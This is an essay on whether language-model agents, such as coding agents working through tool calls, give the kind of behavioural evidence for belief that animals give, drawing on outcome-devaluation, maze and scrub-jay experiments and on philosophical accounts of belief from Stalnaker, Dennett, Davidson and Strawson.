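# Do language-model agents give the evidence from action that animals give for belief?

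## Belief, desire and action, and what a language-model agent is

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that, together with desires, guides what its holder does. Most beliefs are mundane; the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include that one has a head and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Animals cannot report their beliefs as people can, so anyone who credits a dog or a crow with a belief does so because of how it behaves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produced fluent statements before they did much else, and researchers judged them largely by those statements. Developers now also connect language models to software that runs code, edits files or sends messages when the model's output calls for it. The combined system, called a language-model agent, can work through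 a task of many steps. The question of whether behaviour can show belief, which used to arise mainly for animals, therefore now arises for software too.

Suppose a dog watches its owner move the dog food from one cupboard to another, and at dinner time it walks to the new cupboard. Suppose also that a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a login page. The agent runs the program's tests, an error message includes the name of the faulty file, and the agent opens that file next. Both the dog and the agent receive information about where something is, and then behave in a way that fits it. Most people would readily say that the dog believes the food is in the new cupboard, but many would hesitate to say that the agent believes the fault is in that file. Whether they are right to hesitate depends partly on what makes an action evidence of belief.

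### Why an action shows a belief only given a desire

As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, someone who thinks it is going to rain will take an umbrella only if they also think the umbrella will keep the water off and would rather stay dry. A person who likes getting wet can hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella at home. Likewise, the dog's walk to the new cupboard suggests that it believes food is there, if we assume it wants food. If it had just eaten and wanted to stay away from the smell, the same walk would suggest that it believed the food was somewhere else.

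In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief in terms of each other, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies his definitions to language models. On Stalnaker's account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. So the dog believes the food is in the new cupboard if it tends to act in ways that would get it what it wants in a world where the food is there.

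Each definition deliberately mentions the other state, because an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. A single action is always consistent with several combinations of the two. The observer can narrow these down either by watching many actions in varied circumstances, or by fixing the desire independently and inferring the belief from the action.

Even with the desire fixed, one choice gives only a rough reading. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a medical decision that shows why. A model has to decide whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. Let *p* be its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, *M* the cost of missing a sick patient and *T* the cost of testing a healthy one. Testing is the better choice when

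*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *T*, that is, when *p* > *T* / (*T* + *M*).

If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above one third. If the needless test is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds. An observer who sees only the recommendation to test, and does not know how the model weighs the two errors, cannot tell which threshold its estimate has passed.

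Researchers studying people often use money so that they know what the person wants. If someone can choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, the choice shows which they think is more likely, since nearly everyone wants the dollar. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works on a language model, which cannot receive the payment and might not care about it. An experimenter can instead state a goal in the instructions. The programmer's request to repair the login page can then serve as the known desire, as hunger does for the dog, provided that the agent really is working towards that goal.

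### Three accounts of what a belief is

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have beliefs, and which view is correct affects how strongly an action can support the claim that a system has them.

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder use a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett, a prominent interpretationist, compared this kind of prediction with two others. We can use the laws of physics to predict how a diver will fall, and our knowledge of what hearts are for to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But when a woman boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks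 up on provisions, we can see the pattern only if we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming.

This sets a fairly low bar for belief. Dennett accepted that a sophisticated enough chess computer would have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness. But it still excludes some things. On Dennett's view, a belief about the temperature would explain nothing about a thermostat, because we can already predict everything it does from its design.

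Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically would. In an example from Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge goes to it when they want a beer, says yes when asked whether there is any, and is surprised to find the shelf empty. People can fit such a pattern to different degrees, as they can with a personality trait. A man may sincerely say that women and men are equally intelligent and still be surprised whenever a woman makes a clever remark in a meeting. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. A language-model agent that says one thing and acts on another could naturally be described the same way.

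Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise, as part of the profile. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude in *AI Wellbeing* that, on this view, if artificial systems cannot be conscious, they can be borderline believers at best, however well they act. Other dispositionalists leave out conscious experience, so for them a machine's behaviour and reasoning are enough for belief.

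Representationalism, probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, holds that a belief is an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. When you want a beer, for example, you retrieve a stored representation that there is beer in the fridge, combine it with the desire and walk to the kitchen. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, required such states to be capable of being true or false, to have causal powers, and to behave roughly as beliefs do in everyday psychology.

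An imaginary case in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Interpretationists and dispositionalists can say from his behaviour alone that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, because they think believing consists in the pattern of actual and possible behaviour, though a dispositionalist of Schwitzgebel's kind would also want to know whether he is conscious. For a representationalist, the behaviour is an effect of belief and strong evidence of it, but something else could in principle have produced it. A representation might also be stored and hardly ever affect what its owner does, and Schwitzgebel complains that representationalists leave it largely open how much a stored content has to guide behaviour before it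 counts as a belief.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce longer text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Developers train these models in two main phases. In pre-training, they feed the model the opening of an existing passage, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and slightly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. They repeat this on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The second phase usually includes reinforcement learning. In its most common form, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people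 rate them, and developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings and takes over some of the rating. Developers also add other rewards at this stage, such as a reward for code that passes its tests.

Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with sceptics who conclude from the first phase that a language model cannot know anything, since all it does is predict sequences. They think these sceptics confuse the goal of a process with how a system meets it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of facts might help a model predict text. This argument shows only that such a system could have beliefs.

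Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software, often called a harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's request and uses the model to generate either tool calls or a reply. A tool call is model output that the harness carries out as an operation.

In the login example, one cycle of the loop begins with the observation, which is the text in front of the model. It contains the programmer's request and the latest test output, including an error message that names a file. The model then writes some reasoning, perhaps that the check for expired sessions in that file looks wrong. Next it outputs a tool call, a few words in a fixed format that specify an operation, here opening the file. The harness recognises the format, opens the file and appends its contents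 to the text as the result. The model then runs again on the longer text.

A real task takes many such cycles. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a request to fix one bug leads the agent to read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error and test once more. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, enough to fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. It is a separate question whether a tool call is an action in the same sense as the dog's walk.

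The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run. Whatever the agent has learned about the login fault is in the accumulated text and in the model's computations on it. A second run of the same model, started for another user at the same moment, has none of this information. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the trained model from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context. If anything here believes that the fault is in that file, the instance is a better candidate than the model that thousands of users share.

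Some agents also keep written records. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants were agents that stored their observations, plans and general conclusions as English sentences in a "memory stream". One agent, which started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs even by Fodor's standard, because the sentences can be true or false and help to cause what the agent does. The argument is good but limited, because the sentences affect behaviour only through the language model that reads them. If the model ignored a sentence, the sentence would still be in the file, but we would not call it a belief.

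### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can examine a language model's internal state much more easily than a dog's. As the model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that make up its temporary internal state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify some feature of the situation from those activations alone.

The standard example is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

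The probe's success does not establish that the model keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from that list. The activations would then contain information about the board that the model did not use. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations so that the probe would read a square as, say, white instead of black, and check whether the model's predicted moves change to suit the altered board. In the Othello model, the predicted moves did change in this way.

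Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model which represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false.
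- **Uniformity.** It should take the same form across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should draw on it, in the way one draws on a belief, when it settles what to output.

The first condition is weaker than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy and tested them on statements containing "not". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though some of the probes had been trained on negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

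Use is the condition that concerns action, and it is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But Stalnaker's point about belief and desire applies to the model's internal representations too, because predicting the switch requires knowing what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, though they would say quite different things.

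In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein had a practical reason to start with language models' internals, because the models did so little that their behaviour gave researchers few clues. That reason is weaker now. In 2026 Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, test their work and change course when a plan fails, but still expect the question of belief to be easier to settle on a representationalist view, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

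Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less hopeful about what that access can deliver. Their example is acceptance, the attitude of a person who treats a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. An accepted claim can guide output, turn up across many subjects and fit reasonably well with other claims, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake it for a belief. But acceptance shifts with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to the next. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does, much as someone studying belief in an animal has to.

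## How action became evidence of belief in animals

Ants of some species carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers this behaviour. Starzak and Newen point out in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that anyone who knows an ant has registered the smell can predict more or less exactly what it will do next. We do not need to suppose that the ant believes anything about its nestmate or wants a clean nest.

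Someone who expects rain may or may not take an umbrella, depending on what else they believe and what they want. Starzak and Newen take from the philosopher Kim Sterelny the idea that beliefs are "decoupled" from action, meaning that a belief bears on many possible actions without being tied to any one of them. Anyone asking whether an animal has beliefs therefore has to look for this kind of flexibility, and an animal can behave in reliable and complicated ways without having it.

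### Fixed routines and habits

The piping plover, a small shorebird, does something much more impressive than the ant when a predator approaches its nest on foot. It pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers treat people as potential predators, but they can learn that a particular person is harmless if that person has come close before without attacking the nest. This learning changes only what triggers the broken-wing display. Once a plover has classed something near its nest as a predator, the display is its only response. Starzak and Newen therefore think the plover has what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that describes a situation and directs a response to it at the same time.

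Habits are harder to spot, because an animal often acquires one by working for something it wants. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may drive to the office instead, making each turn skilfully without thinking about where it leads. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a rat holds a representation of the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action but performs a habit more automatically, without one, and enough practice can turn the action into a habit. A rat that presses a lever to get food may look exactly like one that presses it from habit, so an experimenter has to change something and see which rat adjusts.

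### Outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported such an experiment in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. A control group received the pellets and injections separately. Both groups were then given access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group.

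The pellets had to be switched off during the test because otherwise the first group would have found out that pressing now led to something nasty, and that experience could have weakened even a blind habit. Neither group had any new experience of pressing the lever before the test. The rats in the first group had learned at one time that pressing brings pellets and at another that the pellets were bad, and they pressed less because they put the two together. The control group rules out the possibility that lithium chloride simply makes rats sluggish.

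If pressing were a habit, triggered directly by the sight of the lever, the change in the pellets' value would make no difference until the rat encountered them again. *Investigating habits* describes a similar experiment by Adams in which rats pressed less after the change, unless they had kept practising long after they had learned the task.

A rat can also fail this test even though it is working towards a goal. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill once. These rats pressed less the next time only if they had tasted the sucrose again in between. The experimenters proposed that the illness left the rats with an aversion they did not yet know about, and that they discovered how unpleasant sucrose had become only when they tasted it again. On this account, it was sensible for a rat to keep pressing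 until then.

The 2005 experiments add a further complication. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for a reward, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After one session with sucrose as the reward, they injected eight rats with lithium chloride immediately and the other eight six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

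Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes influenced the rats' actions. The first action depended on how good or bad the rat had found the sucrose. The second came right before the reward, and they think a Pavlovian process influenced it. In such a process, cues associated with food attract an animal whether or not approaching them does any good. So the second action, which changed sooner, was probably weaker evidence that the rat was acting on what it believed and wanted. A drop in responding after devaluation is stronger evidence when the experimenter has ruled out this simpler kind of attraction.

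### Heyes and Dickinson's standard

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a general standard they had proposed five years earlier. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result, which together make the action rational. For example, pressing a lever is rational for an animal that believes this produces sucrose and wants sucrose.

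Devaluation tests for the desire, and an experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action causes. Wayne Hershberger did this with chicks by making a food bowl retreat when a chick approached it and come closer when the chick walked away. A chick that understood the effect of its movements would have learned to walk away from the food, but Hershberger's chicks mostly kept running after it. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food, though it looks purposeful, does not depend on a belief that approaching gets it food.

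Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who study animal minds, objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been often enough for them to keep believing that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with results from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food returned after each signal, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

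This is a good answer to the objection. The pigeon went back to pecking because food had arrived when it was not pecking. A belief that pecking brings food might survive on occasional success, but this was evidence against the belief, so the belief cannot explain the return. A simple association can explain it, because whenever the signal again came before food, it became attractive again and the pigeon pecked at it.

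Heyes and Dickinson do not treat any one test as decisive. If an animal does not adjust its behaviour, it may lack the belief, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. In their example, a researcher makes rats thirsty instead of hungry and expects them to work harder for sugar water. The rats change their behaviour only if they have previously drunk the sugar water and eaten food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the sugar water.

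Heyes and Dickinson worry even more about the opposite mistake, seeing beliefs where there are none. People readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even when a sunflower turns towards the light, and Heyes and Dickinson think that talk of animal beliefs will not be credible until someone can specify when it would be wrong. They argue that natural behaviour is a poor guide because evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so behaviour that involves no reasoning will look rational in ordinary conditions. For example, running towards food is nearly always a good way to get it. An observer can see whether an animal is responding to what its action achieves only in an arrangement that its ancestors never met, such as a food bowl that moves away as the animal approaches.

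Their standard excludes some beliefs. They accept that a belief might cause a response unrelated to its content, as when someone blushes at a thought, but they leave such cases out because nobody has shown how to distinguish them from reactions that involve no belief. Their tests also concern beliefs about the effects of one's own actions, whereas many of the beliefs that people attribute to animals are about where things are.

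### Latent learning and new routes

Edward Tolman tried to show that rats learn where things are, while many psychologists of his time held that animals learn only to repeat rewarded responses. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day, some with food at the end and some without. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, rats that first found food on day 11 performed as well on day 12 as rats that had found it every day. One reward could hardly have taught a rat the whole series of correct turns. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout before they found food but had not used what they knew until they had a reason to. If so, the rats had stored information before they had any particular use for it and later used it for a new goal, as a person does with a belief.

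Tolman's best-known experiment, published with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946, tested whether rats could work out a route they had never taken. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reconstruct the procedure in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. Tolman's team trained 56 female rats to cross a round table and follow a winding path to a food box, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. For the test, they removed the box, blocked the old path and set up 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and nine chose the next most popular path. Tolman took this as evidence that rats have a "cognitive map", a representation of a place that they can use to plan new routes through it.

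Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat the result. Duvelle and Grieves examined 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% the subjects preferred paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they had no preference. Some of the successes are also doubtful, since in two of the studies the people who took the shortcut were mainly heading for a visual cue. In the original experiment, Tolman and colleagues left the six leftmost paths, which were shorter and led away from the food, out of their count. If a rat chose one of these, they counted its next choice instead. None of this fully explains why the original result was so strong, but Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the experiment on its own is poor evidence for cognitive maps.

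Heyes and Dickinson's worry applies even to an animal that has something like a map. A bee might store directions and distances that steer its flight in a fixed way, and an observer could call this a map without showing that it represents anything to the bee. Heyes and Dickinson would want to see the bee do something that makes sense given what the map represents, in a situation where a fixed response would go wrong. Tolman may not have meant "cognitive map" the way later psychologists understood it. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers distort Tolman's 1948 article when they treat it as an early theory of mental representation.

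### What scrub jays remember about their food

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms, unlike peanuts, go bad over time. *Time in mind* describes how Clayton and Dickinson used these facts in 1998 to study what the birds remember. They used hand-raised jays so that they could control what each bird knew about worms. Birds in the Degrade group had the chance to learn that worms go bad, while birds in the Replenish group had only found them fresh. Each bird hid both foods and then searched for them after either 4 hours or 124 hours, a little over five days.

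After 4 hours, the birds in the Degrade group looked for worms. After 124 hours, they avoided their worm sites and looked for peanuts. The Replenish birds looked for worms after both delays. Clayton and Dickinson had removed all the food before the test, so no smell or disturbed sand could guide the search. The birds dug where there was no food, and the pattern of their mistakes matched what they had hidden, where and how long ago.

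If jays were born with a tendency to avoid old worm sites, or forgot about worms sooner than about peanuts, the Replenish birds would also have switched to peanuts. The timing matters because, as *Episodic memory in animals?* notes, going to the right place for the right thing might need only a learned association, as when a rat learns to press a left-hand lever for water and a right-hand one for food. In a later study, the jays hid worms in one half of a tray and peanuts in the other, 120 hours apart, which showed that they were not relying on how familiar the trays looked.

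*Why might animals remember?* reports that jays also revise their predictions about hidden food when they discover that other items of the same kind have decayed at an unexpected rate. They can even learn the opposite pattern and search for worms after a long interval but not a short one. A bird that could only follow a fixed rule, such as "leave old worms alone", would do neither. Researchers who study this kind of memory make such flexibility part of its definition. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, an animal must store what happened, where and when as a single memory, in a form that does not specify how the animal will later use it.

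Some psychologists would still look for a simpler explanation. *What can associative learning do for planning?* presents a computer model of an animal that learns only by attaching values to situations and to its own behaviours. Simulations with this model matched the main patterns in two well-known studies of planning, one on orangutans and bonobos and one on ravens. Neither study tested jays recovering food, so the simulations do not explain Clayton and Dickinson's results. But they suggest that behaviour can look like foresight when an animal has learned only from past rewards, so experiments in which a new fact changes an old plan are more valuable than experiments in which an animal merely performs well.

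### Two arguments against animal belief

Some philosophers think that no experiment of this kind could show that an animal has beliefs. Donald Davidson, the most influential of them, gave two connected reasons. One concerns what a belief is about. Suppose a dog barks up a tree, and we say it believes there is a squirrel in the tree. As Starzak and Newen explain the argument, Davidson held that a belief is about squirrels because of its place among many other beliefs, for instance that squirrels are animals, that they climb and that they are smaller than trees. Someone who had none of these other beliefs, or was wrong about nearly all of them, would not be thinking about squirrels at all. Few people would credit a dog with an endless stock of true beliefs about squirrels and trees, so Davidson thought it made no sense to credit the dog with even one.

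Davidson's other reason, given in 1982, is that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then find the pocket empty. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, I must recognise that what I believed was false, which requires the concept of a belief. To have that concept, I must grasp the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be. Davidson thought that creatures come to grasp this difference only by communicating with one another about a shared world, and that this kind of communication requires language. He concluded that a creature without language has no concept of belief, and so no beliefs.

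*Animal Belief* (2000) finds Davidson's argument inadequate but extends it to defend the same conclusion. On this account, a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. When a dog finds the food cupboard empty, either someone has moved the food or the dog was wrong about where it was. To distinguish these possibilities, the dog would have to think about how things might have been, which supposedly requires language.

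Stephen Stich reached a more cautious conclusion in 1979. He agreed that a belief gets its content from the beliefs around it, but did not think that a believer needs an endless number of them, so animals might have beliefs. However, we describe beliefs in our own words, which fit only a believer who shares enough of our other beliefs. A dog does not know what we know about squirrels, so "there is a squirrel in the tree" is not quite what it believes, and we have no better words. Some philosophers read Stich as denying that animals have beliefs, but Starzak and Newen argue that his point concerns our evidence. If we can never say what an animal believes, we are not justified in explaining anything it does by its beliefs.

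### How defenders of animal belief reply

Davidson's argument about surprise seems to conflate being corrected with knowing that one has been corrected. A jay that learns that worms have rotted faster than usual searches somewhere else next time. It has changed how it takes the world to be, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it had to think about its own earlier opinion. This reply fits Ruth Barcan Marcus's version of dispositionalism, in which a believer is disposed to act as if a state of affairs obtains, and what they believe is that state of affairs, not a sentence describing it. On this account, a thirsty dog that runs towards a mirage can believe there is water ahead, just as its thirsty owner can, though only the owner can put it into words.

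Davidson could answer that such a disposition is not yet a belief, because the dog has no standard by which its state could be right or wrong. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley agrees that an animal acts for reasons of its own only if it can make mistakes and its reasons are connected with one another, but thinks that animals can meet these conditions. An animal may be able to reason in one setting, such as dealing with its companions, without being able to apply the same reasoning to every other subject. Hurley calls such settings "islands of practical rationality". A human adult can use almost any belief in thinking about almost anything, but it is hard to see why acting for a reason would require that ability.

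Starzak and Newen reply to Stich that we rarely meet such a demanding standard for people either. A boy called Davy comes home crying after his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy does not know his teacher's name, but his mother has explained why he is crying. No two people have exactly the same beliefs about anything, but we understand one another well enough by describing each other's beliefs approximately. We can do the same for a dog as long as the description helps us predict what it does next. Starzak and Newen add that we can have good reason to think an animal has beliefs before we know what they are, because flexible behaviour across many situations is evidence of the right kind of internal state.

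Starzak and Newen ask for three things before crediting an animal with a particular belief. First, its behaviour must be flexible in a way that the plover's is not. Second, it must have internal states that mainly carry information and that it can combine with one another and with different desires. These states must have some structure, so that the animal can represent one object as having several properties and one property as belonging to several objects. The grey parrot Alex, for example, could represent the same object as red, round and wooden. Third, the animal must be able to take in new information, sort it and adjust its existing states to fit. Rats in an eight-arm maze can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in another arm at midday, and they can learn a new arrangement when the experimenter changes it. Starzak and Newen think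 these rats combine information about food, place and time, and so have at least a basic kind of belief.

Animals can meet these conditions to different degrees. A vervet monkey's representation of an eagle is closely tied to one way of escaping, but the monkey can use what it knows about its companions' relationships in many ways. Starzak and Newen therefore treat flexibility as a measure of how belief-like a state is. One objection is that even frogs would then have beliefs of a sort, and Starzak and Newen accept that there is no sharp line. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) proposes a stricter test, on which at least some of an animal's representations must have a language-like structure and the animal must form and update them much as people do. It still predicts that a vast number of species will pass and that the lower limit will be blurred.

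The graded view seems the most reasonable for unfamiliar cases, because it focuses on particular abilities that researchers can test separately. Five features of behaviour stand out from these experiments and arguments, and researchers can look for all of them in language-model agents as well as animals.

- Sensitivity to changed goals: the animal acts differently once it no longer wants the result, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did.
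- Sensitivity to changed facts: it acts differently when it learns that the world has changed or that an action has a new effect, as jays do when food decays at an unexpected rate.
- Transfer to new situations: it uses what it learned in one setting to do something it has not practised, as a rat would if it worked out a shortcut.
- Information-seeking: it investigates when it lacks information that matters to its choice. Tolman's rats may have been doing this when they explored several paths before running to the end of one.
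- Errors that a false belief would explain: when it goes wrong, it does what would have worked if the world had been as it took it to be, like the jays that dug for food Clayton and Dickinson had removed.

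## Whether language without action can be enough for belief

A text-only model is a language model that takes in and produces only text and has no tools. Unlike a scrub jay, which acts without speaking, it can act only by producing language. Few leading systems are still this limited, but the text-only model is a useful test case because it separates language from most of the other things that believers do. A sceptic about its beliefs can argue as follows.

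1. Belief requires a state that guides action.
2. A text-only model does not act.
3. So a text-only model has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Whether the premise about belief is true by definition depends on what it means to say that a belief, together with desires, guides what its holder does. It could mean that the belief has affected something the holder did, or only that it would if the holder were able to act. The premise about models is not obvious either, because telling people things is a kind of action.

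### What the animal experiments leave open

Adams and Dickinson's rats and Clayton and Dickinson's jays had no language. If these animals have beliefs, Davidson was wrong that belief requires language, but it does not follow that belief requires action. Action can be evidence of belief without being necessary for it, just as a fever can show that a child is ill even though a child can be ill without one.

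More experiments of the same kind would not settle whether belief requires the ability to act, because the animals in them can all act. They also all breathe, and nobody concludes from this that belief requires breathing. The sceptic can fairly reply that the rat's belief helps to explain its actions and not its breathing. But this reply concerns only what a belief does in a creature that can act. We also need cases in which a creature seems to have beliefs and cannot act at all.

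### Believers that cannot act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and a great interest in the local weather. A weather watcher may believe that clouds are gathering and hope for rain, but its body gives it no way of behaving, and it is not even disposed to behave. Strawson assumes materialism in an earlier chapter, *'Mental'*, so the weather watchers are meant to be wholly physical. If such creatures are possible, a state can be a belief without guiding action.

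Interpretationists have a reason to reject Strawson's story of the weather watchers. If to have beliefs is to behave in ways that those beliefs best explain, a creature that never behaves has none, and calling it a believer assumes the point at issue. A defender of Strawson can answer that the weather watchers' beliefs still have effects. A watcher that believes a storm is coming expects wind, is surprised when the air stays still, and changes its mind about the clouds. These effects distinguish believing that a storm is coming from idly picturing one. A representationalist could accept them as the causal role that a belief needs, even though they produce no movement. Some philosophers question the causal role itself. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, says it is ill-founded to think that a belief plays a causal role when a person acts on it.

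The story may persuade us mainly because it describes the weather watchers as conscious. Owens (2014), like Schwitzgebel, counts dispositions to think and feel as part of believing, and a weather watcher could have these without the dispositions to act. Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything, so one could accept that weather watchers have beliefs and still deny that a text-only model does.

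A more familiar case is a woman who is fully conscious after an injury but cannot move, even to blink. A nurse tells her that her brother will visit at three. She looks forward to it, and when he hasn't come by half past three, she is disappointed. It would be very odd to say that she lost all her beliefs when she was injured, or that she cannot believe what the nurse says.

She formed her belief about the visit after the injury and has never acted on it, so not every belief needs a history of guiding action. But perhaps the person who holds it must have acted on other beliefs in the past. To test this, suppose that another woman has been unable to move since before she was born, but can see and hear and has slowly come to understand what people around her say. It is uncertain whether anyone could learn a language this way, since children learn so much by handling things and getting responses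 from people. If she could, though, never having acted would be a poor reason to deny that she believes it is raining when she sees rain on the window.

A defender of the premise might point out that both women's brains have systems for planning and starting movements. If doctors could repair the damage, or connect the women's brains to a device that moved a cursor, the women's beliefs would affect what they did. So perhaps belief requires a state that would guide action if nothing prevented it, or one whose function is to guide action. This reasonable revision allows both women to have beliefs, and it explains why the weather watchers are more controversial, since they have no damaged systems for action that could be repaired.

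The revised premise is much less useful, however, for arguing that language models lack beliefs. When developers connect a model to a harness that lets it use tools, the same information that would have shaped its advice about a login page can determine which file it opens. Developers usually train models further to use tools, so a text-only model may not have been ready to act before that training. But a woman who had never moved would also have a lot to learn if doctors gave her the use of her hands.

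The version about function raises a similar difficulty. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, because training keeps the parameter settings that reduce a model's errors. If the comparison holds, a model's internal states can have functions, including helping to produce suitable text. Helping to produce text counts as guiding action only if producing text is a way of acting.

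### Whether answering a question is an action

A doctor who writes "stop taking the tablets" has acted by giving advice, even though the patient has to carry it out. If a text-only model can advise or assert in the same sense, the premise that it does not act is false.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, as people do, because it understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, for instance, it answers Paris. They hold that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They also hold that answering is a speech act and therefore an action, and that anything that acts has intentions and goals.

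They treat these connections as reasonable inferences, not as true by definition. For example, they think it is reasonable to infer an intention from an action unless there is strong evidence against it. They also think the parts of the case support each other. Because beliefs help guide actions, evidence that a system acts strengthens the case that it believes things, and evidence that it believes things strengthens the case that it really asserts them.

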